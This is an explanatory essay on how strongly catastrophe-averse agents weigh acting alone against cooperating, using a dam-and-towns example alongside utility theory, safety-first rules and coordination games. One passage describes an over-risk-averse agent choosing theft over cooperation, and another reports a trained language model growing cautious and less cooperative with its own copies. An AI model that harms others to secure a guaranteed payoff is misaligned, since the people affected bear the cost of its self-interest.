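# How agents strongly averse to catastrophe should choose between acting alone and cooperating

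## The decision and the ideas needed to analyse it

An agent is catastrophe-averse if its utility function, or whatever rule it decides by, gives disastrous outcomes far more weight than ordinary losses. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a piece of software. Floods, epidemics and wars usually threaten many agents at once, so a catastrophe-averse agent often has to choose between protecting itself, joining others in a common defence, and leaving that defence to them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, covers part of this problem. Game theory covers the rest, because the result of each agent's choice depends on what the others choose.

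In a small example of the problem, $N$ towns lie in a valley below a weakening dam. Each can pay a contribution cost $c = 1$ towards repairs, and the repair succeeds if at least $M$ towns pay. If fewer pay, the dam bursts with probability $r$, and every unprotected town suffers the catastrophe loss $L$. A town may instead spend $d = 5$ on a wall that protects only itself. All these amounts are in units of utility, with zero for a town that spends nothing and stays dry. The size of $L$ reflects the town's aversion to catastrophe. At $L = 1{,}000$, a flood is a thousand times as bad as paying a share of the repair.

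Apart from the wall, this is close to the collective-risk game, a standard model of climate negotiations. *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas* (Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version in which each of $N$ agents starts with an endowment and may give up $c$ of it. If fewer than $M$ give, everyone loses what they have kept, with probability $r$. When $r = 1$, all agents end a failed round with nothing, so those who gave are no worse off than those who didn't. The towns, however, lose $L$ on top of anything they have paid, so paying into a failed repair is strictly worse than not paying.

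### What "acting alone" can mean

A town can act alone in three ways. It can build its own wall, repair the dam for everyone, or do something that might collapse the dam and flood the whole valley, such as opening an old sluice to lower the water. Advice that suits one of these can be badly wrong for another.

The wall is a case of self-reliance. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) introduces its experiments with a similar example, in which people on a coast can build a dam round the village or round their own house. In the laboratory, groups of four players, with 90 units each on average, could fund a common solution costing 180, or each player could buy a private one. Players who ended up with neither lost whatever they had kept. When no private solution was available, 78% of groups funded the common one. When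 a private solution cost 45, the same as an equal share of the common one, none of the groups with equal endowments funded the common solution, and 93% of their members solved the problem individually. Acting alone wasted nothing at that price, but cooperation had already been falling as the private price came down from 75. A town considering a wall has to weigh its price against the chance that the common effort fails, and its neighbours have to allow for one fewer likely contributor.

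Whether one town can save the valley depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) observed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had traditionally added them up. But sometimes the smallest effort sets the level of protection (the weakest link), and sometimes the largest does (the best shot). *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives examples involving states. One country could build a missile system to deflect an asteroid, while eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Even the asteroid defence tends to be underfunded, because each capable state would rather another paid for it.

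In the valley example, suppose a town can pay all $M$ shares itself and expects the others to pay nothing. If $M = 3$, the whole repair costs 3, which is less than a wall, so a sufficiently frightened town does best to mend the dam for everyone. If $M = 6$, the wall is the cheaper way for that town to stay dry, although spending one more unit would protect the whole valley. The analysis here depends on who pays for something that benefits everyone.

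Opening the sluice raises a different problem, which can arise even among towns that all mean well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider initiatives that any one of several agents can take and that affect them all. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that it would do more good than harm, and the temperature drops for everybody. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that every agent wants what is best for the group. The agents disagree about whether the initiative is a good one, and some of them are wrong. We therefore need to analyse how far an agent should trust its own judgement.

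### One town

Take away the neighbours for a moment. A single town below the dam faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and the usual tool for that is expected utility: the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. In symbols,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

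Let the dam burst with probability $p_0$ if the town does nothing and $p_1$ if it pays for the repair. Doing nothing has an expected utility of $-p_0L$, and repairing has $-c - p_1L$. The town should therefore repair when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > c,$$

that is, when the fall in the chance of a burst, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost. If the repair lowers the chance from 10% to 2%, the town should pay once $L$ is above 12.5.

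The wall complicates this. Assume that it never fails, so that it costs 5 and leaves no risk at all, while the repair leaves 2%. The best choice then changes twice as $L$ grows:

| Catastrophe loss $L$ | Do nothing | Repair | Build the wall | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −1.2 | −5 | Do nothing |
| 20 | −2 | −1.4 | −5 | Repair |
| 100 | −10 | −3 | −5 | Repair |
| 1,000 | −100 | −21 | −5 | Build the wall |

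Above $L = 200$, the remaining 2% risk outweighs the extra cost of the wall. So even with no neighbours to consider, a greater fear of the flood strengthens the case for whichever measure leaves the least risk, almost regardless of cost, and that measure is not always mending the dam.

These answers depend on how much worse a flood is than a repair bill, not just on whether it is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the walker's utilities are 10 for being dry with free hands, 5 for being dry with an umbrella and 0 for being wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying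 every utility by the same positive number changes no decision, so setting $c = 1$ is only a choice of unit. Each town's $L$ measures the flood against that town's own repair bill, so a town with $L = 1{,}000$ would not necessarily suffer more than a neighbour with $L = 100$. It is a separate question whether a single large number is a good way to represent aversion to catastrophe, compared with a curved utility function or a rule that puts safety first.

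### Several towns

With neighbours, the chance of a burst is no longer a fact about concrete and water. It depends on what the other towns do, and they are making the same calculation. Take ten towns, of which six must pay, with $L = 100$ and an even chance of a burst if the repair fails. Suppose also that a successful repair removes the danger completely and that nobody gets a refund if it fails. One town's expected utilities are then:

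| | Fewer than 5 others pay | Exactly 5 others pay | 6 or more others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −51 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Build the wall | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The town's best reply is different in each column. If fewer than five others are paying, it should build its wall. If exactly five are, it should pay, because it is pivotal: its contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold. If six or more are, it does best by doing nothing. If the town cannot tell which column it is in, building the wall is its only safe choice.

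In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test: if everyone announced their choices at once, nobody would want to reconsider. They also point out that if the advice given to a whole group is not an equilibrium, at least one member would do better to ignore it while the others followed it.

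If no town chooses at random, the valley has two sorts of equilibrium. In one, exactly six towns pay and four do nothing, at a total cost of 6. If a payer dropped out, the repair would fail, and the other four have no reason to spend anything. There are 210 ways to pick the six, which is itself a difficulty. In the other, all ten towns build walls, at a total cost of 50. No town can do better by changing its choice alone, since a single payment would not mend the dam. Both outcomes pass the announcement test, although one costs the valley more than eight times as much as the other. If the threshold is $M = 1$, the game becomes a volunteer's dilemma, where one payer is enough and each town hopes another will pay. If it is $M = N$, the game becomes a stag hunt, where joint action is best for all but unsafe for a town that doubts the others will pay.

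The best-known game of this family, the prisoner's dilemma, requires a change to the dam example. Suppose there is no threshold and no wall, and each payment by either of the valley's two towns cuts the chance of a burst by one percentage point. With $L = 75$, a payment is worth 0.75 to each town and costs the payer 1. Compared with nobody paying, a town gains 0.5 if both pay, gains 0.75 if only the other pays, and loses 0.25 if it pays alone. Not paying is better by 0.25 whatever the other town does, so neither pays, and both end up worse off than if both had paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this ordering of payoffs, from best to worst: holding back alone, joint cooperation, joint refusal, and cooperating alone. With this ordering, joint refusal is the only equilibrium.

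But if the loss doubles to $L = 150$, the dilemma disappears. A payment is now worth 1.5 to the town that makes it, so each town should pay regardless of what the other does. An analyst who assumes that the towns are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore also assuming that they do not mind the flood very much.

### Free-riding and the fear of wasted effort

A repaired dam is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition: one person's use of the good leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it. The dam meets both conditions, because one town's safety takes nothing from the next town's, and the six towns that paid cannot exclude the four that did not. The wall doesn't meet the second condition, because it protects only its buyer.

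Where nobody can exclude non-payers, an agent can free-ride by enjoying protection that others pay for without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the incentive to free-ride can cause harm even when nobody free-rides. If every town waits for the others to pay, the repair never happens and there is no protection to free-ride on. The problem can also arise without a prisoner's dilemma. People may try to avoid paying for a police force that millions of others support, yet would join a local patrol if there were no police. The towns in the ten-town example are in much the same position, because each is happy to let six others pay but is willing to pay if only five others do.

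A town can also withhold its payment without wanting a free ride. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates the temptation to free-ride from the fear of wasted effort with a game about a dike that must reach six feet to hold back a river. If the others build the dike, a helper gets 900 and an idler gets 950, so free-riding gains 50. If the others stay at home, a helper loses 100 in wasted effort. Avoiding that loss is not free-riding, because nobody else is working. Tabarrok imagines a population in which nobody would knowingly free-ride, but each person is unaware that the others feel the same. If they each expect the others to stay at home, they will stay at home too, and the plain will flood even though nobody wanted to free-ride.

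Gross and his co-authors similarly distinguish greed from fear. A free rider may be acting from either. Someone who pays for private protection gets nothing from other people's contributions, so greed for those contributions cannot be the motive, but fear that the others will not do their part could be. In the valley, a penalty for not paying would deter a greedy town, whereas a frightened town needs some reason to believe that the others will pay.

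For a catastrophe-averse town, greed is often a weaker motive than fear, because free-riding saves it 1 and it would lose $L$ in a flood. The town most needs to know which probability $L$ multiplies. This may be the chance that the repair falls one payment short because the town stayed out, or the chance that the others fall short after the town has relied on them and gone without a wall. With the sluice, it is the chance that the town has misjudged the dam. The town has to settle whose failure it fears, and how much it would lose from that failure, before its fear of the flood can count as a reason to join the others or stay apart from them.

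## Choosing a utility function that penalises catastrophe

A town can represent its aversion to the flood as a single number $L$, a curved utility function or a safety-first rule. The choice matters because two of these methods can lead the same town to opposite decisions about the same dam.

To compare them, suppose a town has wealth of 100 and can either contribute to repairing the dam or build a low wall. Contributing costs 1 and cuts the chance of a burst from 10% to 2%, but a burst would still take everything the town has. The wall costs 3 and leaves the chance of a burst at 10%, but it holds back enough water for the town to keep 40 if the dam bursts.

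| | Dam holds | Dam bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 99 (98% chance) | 0 (2% chance) |
| Low wall | 97 (90% chance) | 40 (10% chance) |

The repair carries a smaller chance of a worse flood.

### Penalties and curves

The simplest method takes ordinary losses at face value and adds a fixed penalty for total destruction:

$$EU(A) = -E_A[x] - P_A(\text{destruction})\,L,$$

where $x$ is the town's ordinary losses, including what it pays for protection, and $L$ is finite. The repair scores $-1 - 0.02L$. The low wall scores −8.7, because the town loses 3 if the dam holds and 60 if it bursts, and never loses everything. The town should therefore repair the dam if $L$ is below 385 and build the wall if it is above.

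This method has a cliff in it. A flood that leaves the town with almost nothing is an ordinary loss, while one that leaves it with nothing is a catastrophe. A concave utility function has no cliff, because each extra unit of wealth adds a little less utility than the one before. One common form has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw},$$

where $w$ is wealth and a larger $a$ means a stronger aversion to risk. With $a = 0.05$, the utilities of having 0, 40, 97 and 99 are 0, 0.865, 0.992 and 0.993. Almost everything worth having comes with the first 40 units, which the wall guarantees. The wall's expected utility is 0.979 and the repair's is 0.973, so the town builds the wall. With $a = 0.01$ the curve is flatter, and the repair comes out ahead by 0.616 to 0.592. The choice switches at an $a$ of about 0.04.

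Risk aversion is "constant" here in the sense that it does not depend on starting wealth. Adding 900 to every outcome multiplies each $e^{-aw}$ by the same factor, so a town with 1,000 that stood to lose the same sums would make the same choice. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, treats this as an advantage because the agent does not take more risks as it grows richer. It is less realistic for towns, since a rich town would presumably mind losing 100 less than a poor one would.

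CARA utility also never rises above 1, however rich the agent becomes. Forethought calculates that an agent with $a = 0.01$ per dollar would prefer a 51% chance of about 394 dollars to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. With $a = 0.000001$, the agent would be nearly neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, but would still prefer a 51% chance of about 3.94 million dollars to a 50% chance of any larger sum. How risk-averse a given value of $a$ makes an agent therefore depends on the sums at stake.

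The value of $a$ can also be too high. Suppose an agent can either cooperate for a 51% chance of 394 dollars or steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success. At $a = 0.01$ it cooperates, but once $a$ passes about 0.07 it steals, because it then cares much more about getting some money than about how much it gets.

Each value of $a$ implies a value of $L$, which is the utility the town loses in falling from 100 to 0 divided by the utility it loses in paying 1, or $(e^{100a} - 1)/(e^{a} - 1)$. This ratio is about 171 when $a = 0.01$ and about 2,900 when $a = 0.05$, so a modest-looking change in $a$ can greatly change how bad the flood is assumed to be.

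### Floors and worst cases

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a different approach in 1952. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes his safety-first rule, which is to minimise the probability of disaster within a budget, provided expected final wealth is at least a chosen disaster level. If that level, or floor, is $f$, the town picks the option with the lowest $P_A(w < f)$ among those with $E_A[w] \geq f$.

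With a floor of 50, the repair is safer because it has a 2% chance of disaster, compared with 10% for the wall. With a floor of 20, the wall has no chance of disaster and becomes the better choice. How far the town falls below the floor makes no difference. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen et al., 2000) suggests that this may be reasonable where anything below the floor is too little to survive on. A town that could rebuild with 40 but not with 0 would need a lower floor.

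A bigger difficulty is that safety-first puts almost no limit on how much an agent must spend to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the town has paid for the repair and can spend another 45 on sensors that cut the chance of a burst from 2% to 1.99%. It would have 54 left if the dam held, and its expected wealth would be about 53. This is still above a floor of 50, so Roy's rule requires the town to buy the sensors. With a finite penalty, it would buy them only if $L$ were above 450,000.

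A stricter version would forbid any option that carries a risk of catastrophe. With a floor of 50, that excludes the repair, the low wall and doing nothing, which leaves the town with no guidance. It is hard to soften the rule so that it allows some trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods but still gives priority to safety. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows this difficulty by proving impossibility results for two plausible versions of the precautionary principle. Some defenders reply that such rules are meant for deep uncertainty, where reliable probabilities are missing, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends earlier impossibility results to those cases.

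Maximin dispenses with probabilities altogether. The agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best:

$$\max_A \min_{o} U(o).$$

A maximin town builds the low wall, because the wall leaves it with at least 40 and the repair might leave it with nothing. It would make the same choice if the repair cut the chance of a burst to one in a billion. Maximin can even make a flood more likely. In the earlier examples, a flooded town loses $L$ on top of anything it has paid. If the town can't buy a wall, its worst outcome is therefore $-L - 1$ if it repairs the dam and $-L$ if it does nothing, so a maximin town leaves the dam alone, however much it fears a flood.

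Maximin has more appeal when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes the rule as tempting in such cases but still subject to serious problems.

People can often tell which of two risks is larger without being able to put a number on either. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised his disaster-avoidance principle for a problem of this kind, nuclear deterrence. A superpower that practises deterrence risks nuclear war, and one that gives it up risks domination by its rival, which is a lesser disaster but a more likely one. Kavka's principle is to choose the option less likely to end in disaster, and he used it to conclude that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds. Under this principle, the town should choose the repair if both of its possible floods are disasters.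 The principle requires only a ranking of the risks, which is less than Roy's rule requires, but it works badly when one disaster is vastly worse than the other. At $L = 10{,}000$, the repair scores −201 and the wall −8.7, so the town would be unwise to choose the repair just because its disaster is less likely.

The results for the same two options are:

| Method | Repair | Low wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
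| Finite penalty, $L = 200$ | −5 | −8.7 | Repair |
| Finite penalty, $L = 1{,}000$ | −21 | −8.7 | Low wall |
| CARA, $a = 0.01$ | 0.616 | 0.592 | Repair |
| CARA, $a = 0.05$ | 0.973 | 0.979 | Low wall |
| Safety-first, floor of 50 | 2% chance of disaster | 10% | Repair |
| Safety-first, floor of 20 | 2% chance of disaster | 0% | Low wall |
| Maximin | Worst outcome 0 | Worst outcome 40 | Low wall |
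| Disaster avoidance | Disaster less likely | Disaster more likely | Repair |

The finite-penalty, CARA and safety-first methods can each lead the town to either answer, depending on the value of $L$, $a$ or the floor, respectively. An adviser therefore needs to report that value as well as the name of the method.

### Penalties without a limit

If a town calls the flood infinitely bad to avoid deciding how large $L$ should be, then any reduction in the chance of a flood, however small, justifies any cost. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the equivalent problem for gains, which they call "recklessness". For any finite payoff and any probability, however tiny, there is a larger finite payoff such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first payoff for certain.

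An analyst can also bring in an infinite penalty without meaning to. Economists often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion,

$$U(y) = \frac{y^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $y$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is the strength of the aversion. When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined functions of this kind with uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose that future growth follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from limited data, and allowing for their possible error makes extreme outcomes more likely than under any single bell curve. The distribution then has a fat tail, which means that the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially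 as the disaster gets larger. Meanwhile the value of an extra unit of consumption in the disaster rises exponentially, and in the end it outruns the falling probability.

Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. As the value society places on its survival grows without limit, the amount it should give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption also grows without limit. The worst and least likely outcomes then dominate the calculation.

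William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He gave a simplified version in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Near zero consumption, let the probability density be proportional to $y^k$, with a smaller $k$ meaning a fatter tail. Multiplying by utility gives a term proportional to $-y^{k+1-\gamma}$, and its sum down to zero is finite only if

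$$k + 2 - \gamma > 0.$$

Expected utility is finite when $\gamma = 2.5$ and $k = 1.5$, but minus infinity when $\gamma = 3.5$ and $k = 1$. The dismal result therefore requires a tail that is fat enough for the strength of the aversion, and a utility function with no lower limit. Nordhaus examined two databases of past collapses in consumption, and their tails did not appear fat enough.

His objection to the utility function bears more directly on the choice of $L$. If an asteroid might end all consumption and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars, a society with this function should pay even if the chance of impact were $10^{-20}$. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He adds that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes do not help anyone choose between policies, however heavily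 they weigh in the total. Likewise, when the town compares the repair with its alternatives, it can ignore any flood that would happen regardless.

Weitzman had already set a minimum level of consumption, or floor, in his original paper. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. With $\gamma = 2$, setting that value at 100 times annual consumption puts the floor at 1% of current consumption, and setting it at 1,000 times puts the floor at 0.1%. The floor removes the infinity, but Weitzman argued in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the finite number that replaces it can be enormous and depends on how the analyst has cut off the tail. He advised trying many functional forms for the extremes and reporting how much the answer changes.

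Nordhaus argues persuasively against an infinite $L$, and Weitzman that choosing a finite one is still a problem. A finite $L$ spares the town from paying everything to remove a negligible risk, but the facts about the dam don't determine what $L$ should be. A finite $L$ can also justify too little prevention. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, warn that formal utility maximisation can lead people to leave catastrophes unprevented when prevention would have been fairly cheap. A town with $L = 1{,}000$ will pay at most 0.1 to remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing everything, and if that seems too little, its $L$ is too low.

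### One town's ruin and the valley's

The methods so far concern what a single town may lose. A council for the whole valley might also care how many towns flood at once, which is a different kind of aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a dislike of a wider spread in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. Its example is the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, travelling together means a 1% chance that both die. Travelling separately lowers that to 0.01%, but raises the chance of losing exactly one of them from zero to 1.98%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. A family might reasonably make the opposite choice, because flying together makes it much less likely that some of them will be left to grieve for the others.

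The valley faces a similar choice. Suppose ten towns can either share one dam that has a 2% chance of failing, or each rely on a wall of its own that has an independent 2% chance of failing. Each town is equally likely to flood either way, so a town concerned only with its own safety has no preference. The chance that all ten flood together is 2% with the dam and about one in a hundred million billion with the walls, although the walls leave an 18% chance that at least one town floods. A council averse to mass catastrophe would choose the separate walls over the shared dam.

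Keeney (1980) proves in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who wants to spread risk equitably must be risk-prone about the number of deaths, which conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. For example, one death is expected among a hundred people whether exactly one of them, not yet identified, is certain to die or each independently faces a 1% risk. The independent risks are fairer because nobody has to be the victim, but they make it possible for several people to die.

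Most of the evidence suggests that people are not catastrophe-averse in this sense. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) found that a majority preferred the certain single death, but in a later study 42 of 53 participants chose the gamble. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point to a preference for the wider spread, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. Most of these choices were hypothetical and involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and wording had a large effect. In one famous problem about a disease, 72% preferred the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when they were described as deaths. These results are weak evidence about how people would treat the possible loss of a whole valley, but they show that an analyst cannot assume that a town's fear of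 its own loss extends to the number of towns lost.

### Choosing a form and testing it

What the town knows about the probabilities should narrow its choice of rule. Stefánsson suggests in *Catastrophic Risk* that a rational response may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither. If the town has numerical probabilities, even rough ones, it can use expected utility. If it can only compare likelihoods, and the disasters are about equally bad, Kavka's principle is a reasonable fallback. Maximin is a last resort, for the reasons already given.

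A town that uses expected utility still has to decide how bad the flood would be. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues that this takes a moral judgement, because whether a small chance of disaster is the most important consideration depends on how bad the disaster is. The town can set limits on $L$ by starting with easy choices. If it would certainly pay for the repair, its $L$ is above 12.5, as in the single-town example. If it would certainly refuse to buy the sensors, its $L$ is below 450,000. Harder choices will narrow this range. For example, a town that would pay at most 5 to remove a 1% chance of destruction has an $L$ of 500.

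The same two cases can test the form of the rule, since there is little reason to trust a rule on hard cases if it fails on plain ones. With no wall for sale, a maximin town refuses the repair. A town that follows Roy's rule with a floor of 50 buys the sensors, and so does a town with an unlimited penalty. CARA gives sensible answers in both cases at $a = 0.05$, but not at $a = 0.2$, where the town would buy the sensors.

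The calculations in the following sections use a finite $L$. In most of them, a town either floods or does not. With only those two outcomes, a CARA function or any other expected-utility function reduces to roughly one number, the loss from a flood relative to the cost of contributing. Using that number directly makes it easy to see how the decision changes with the number of neighbours or their reliability. Nobody knows the right $L$, so it also helps to repeat a calculation with a much smaller and a much larger value. If the towns should repair the dam at both $L = 100$ and $L = 10{,}000$, they can start work without first agreeing on how bad the flood would be.

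## Two agents: how much trust cooperation requires

Suppose the valley has only two towns and the repair needs money from both. Each town decides without knowing what the other will do. One town thinks its neighbour will pay with probability $p$. If the repair fails, the dam is certain to burst, and neither town gets a refund. How large $p$ must be before the town should pay depends on whether it could buy a wall instead.

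### Two thresholds

A town that pays always spends $c$, and it also loses $L$ if its neighbour stays out. Its expected utility is therefore $-c - (1-p)L$. A wall that never fails costs $d$, so paying is at least as good as building when

$$c + (1-p)L \leq d, \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq 1 - \frac{d-c}{L}.$$

If nobody sells walls, the alternative is to do nothing. The repair then fails whatever the neighbour does, and the town loses $L$ for certain. Paying is at least as good when

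$$c + (1-p)L \leq L, \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $d = 5$, the smallest values of $p$ at which the town should pay are:

| Catastrophe loss $L$ | Wall for sale | No wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.001 |

The same increase in aversion moves the two columns in opposite directions because it increases the loss from a different mistake in each. When a town can buy a wall, paying while its neighbour stays out leaves it $L - 4$ worse off than if it had built the wall, whereas building when its neighbour would have paid wastes only 4. A larger $L$ therefore makes misplaced trust more harmful. When no wall is available, a town that pays in vain wastes only 1, since the flood was coming anyway, but a town that fails to match a willing neighbour loses $L - 1$, so a larger $L$ makes misplaced distrust more harmful.

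If $L$ is below 5, the wall costs more than the flood, so a town that doesn't cooperate would do nothing rather than buy the wall. As $L$ rises from 1 to 5, the trust needed for cooperation falls from certainty to 0.2. Above 5, it climbs back towards certainty. A town that moderately fears the flood therefore needs less trust to cooperate than one that fears it very little or very much.

Real walls sometimes fail, and if this one fails with probability $w$, the first threshold becomes $1 - w - (d-c)/L$. At $w = 2\%$, a town never needs more than 98% confidence in its neighbour, however large $L$ is. As in the single-town case, when $L$ is very large, the town only has to compare the chance of a flood under each option. If a failed repair causes a flood only with probability $r$, $rL$ replaces $L$ in both original formulas. At $L = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, the thresholds are 0.92 and 0.02.

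### The stag hunt and risk dominance

Two towns that could each buy a wall are in a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. At $L = 100$, one town's payoffs are:

| | Neighbour pays | Neighbour builds a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1 | −101 |
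| Build a wall | −5 | −5 |

Both towns paying is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both towns building walls. The first is better for both towns, so game theorists call it payoff-dominant. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) proposed a second standard, risk dominance, which measures how safe an equilibrium is when players are unsure of each other. For two identical players with two choices each, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Against such a neighbour, paying has an expected utility of −51 and building a wall has an expected utility of −5, so building walls is risk-dominant.

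The switch happens when the trust needed passes one half. If the agents can buy a wall, this happens at $L = 8$, and above that value greater fear favours the walls. If they can't, it happens at $L = 2$, and above that value greater fear favours the repair.

One frightened town can be enough to make the walls risk-dominant. When the towns differ, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In this game, the walls are risk-dominant if the two towns' trust thresholds add up to more than 1. A town with $L = 6$ needs a $p$ of only 0.33, but if its neighbour has $L = 20$ and needs 0.8, the sum is 1.13, so the calmer town has to allow for its neighbour's fear as well as its own.

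Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two standards conflicted. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome instead. They assumed that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose the towns can only pay or build, $L = 100$, and each gets a slightly inaccurate quote for the wall. If the wall costs less than 1, building is better whatever the neighbour does. A town with a quote of exactly 1 thinks its neighbour is about as likely to have a lower quote as a higher one, so it sees at least an even chance that the neighbour will build. At even odds, building is better if the wall costs less than 51, so the town should build too. The same reasoning then applies to a town with a slightly higher quote, and so on up to 51. A parallel argument starts from quotes so high that paying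 is always better and shows that towns should pay at any quote above 51.

The towns therefore repair the dam only if the wall costs more than about 51, however small the errors in the quotes are. In general the cut-off is $c + L/2$, so at $L = 1{,}000$ the wall would have to cost about 501 for the towns to cooperate. The argument holds only if the errors are private. If both towns read the same published price and know that they have, both equilibria remain, and each town again needs some other basis for predicting what the other will do.

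### What people and a trained model do

Experiments with people partly support risk dominance. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992), paired players each chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a joint option worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing if only one did. The joint option was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80% sure that the other would choose it too. Without communication, almost all pairs settled on the safe option.

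*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined a new experiment with data from eight earlier ones. People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. The amount of trust stag required predicted behaviour better than whether that amount was above one half. The less trust stag required, the more people chose it, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk. The players could lose only modest sums, so the results show how people respond to a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8 but provide little evidence of how they would respond to one of 0.996.

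Something similar happened to a language model during training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies of itself, with every copy receiving the same reward for the team's result. It then tested versions from different stages of training in a stag hunt with eight players and three rounds. At least six players had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed, while hare guaranteed four tokens. Over training, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

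The model's written reasoning became more cautious but not more explicitly self-interested. The share of players who mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% early in training to at least 96% in the later versions. For example, after a first round in which only four players had chosen stag, one player decided that a second attempt was too risky and took the hare. Such caution tends to be self-fulfilling, because each player who takes the hare makes the stag hunt more likely to fail. If each of the other seven players independently had a 56% chance of choosing stag, a player who joined them would succeed about a third of the time.

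Cooperation remained high when the rules enforced it. In a game of contributions to a common fund, players gave 94–97% of their tokens throughout training if they could punish each other. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered only to about half. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation declined where it relied on trust or brought no reward within the game. They studied only one training run, and it was not designed to make the model cautious, so it is unclear why the model became more cautious.

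### Fear of being struck first

Unlike a wall, some forms of self-protection harm others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

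Towns on opposite banks of a swollen river could have the same problem. A breach in one town's levee lowers the river and saves the other town. Suppose a town that holds back while its neighbour attacks loses $L$, and that if both attack, each has an even chance of being the one to flood. Attacking also has a cost $k$ in blame and reprisals. If the neighbour will attack with probability $q$, holding back costs $qL$ on average and attacking costs $k + qL/2$. The town should attack when

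$$q > \frac{2k}{L}.$$

At $k = 10$, a town with $L = 100$ should attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of being attacked. At $L = 1{,}000$, a chance of just over 2% is enough.

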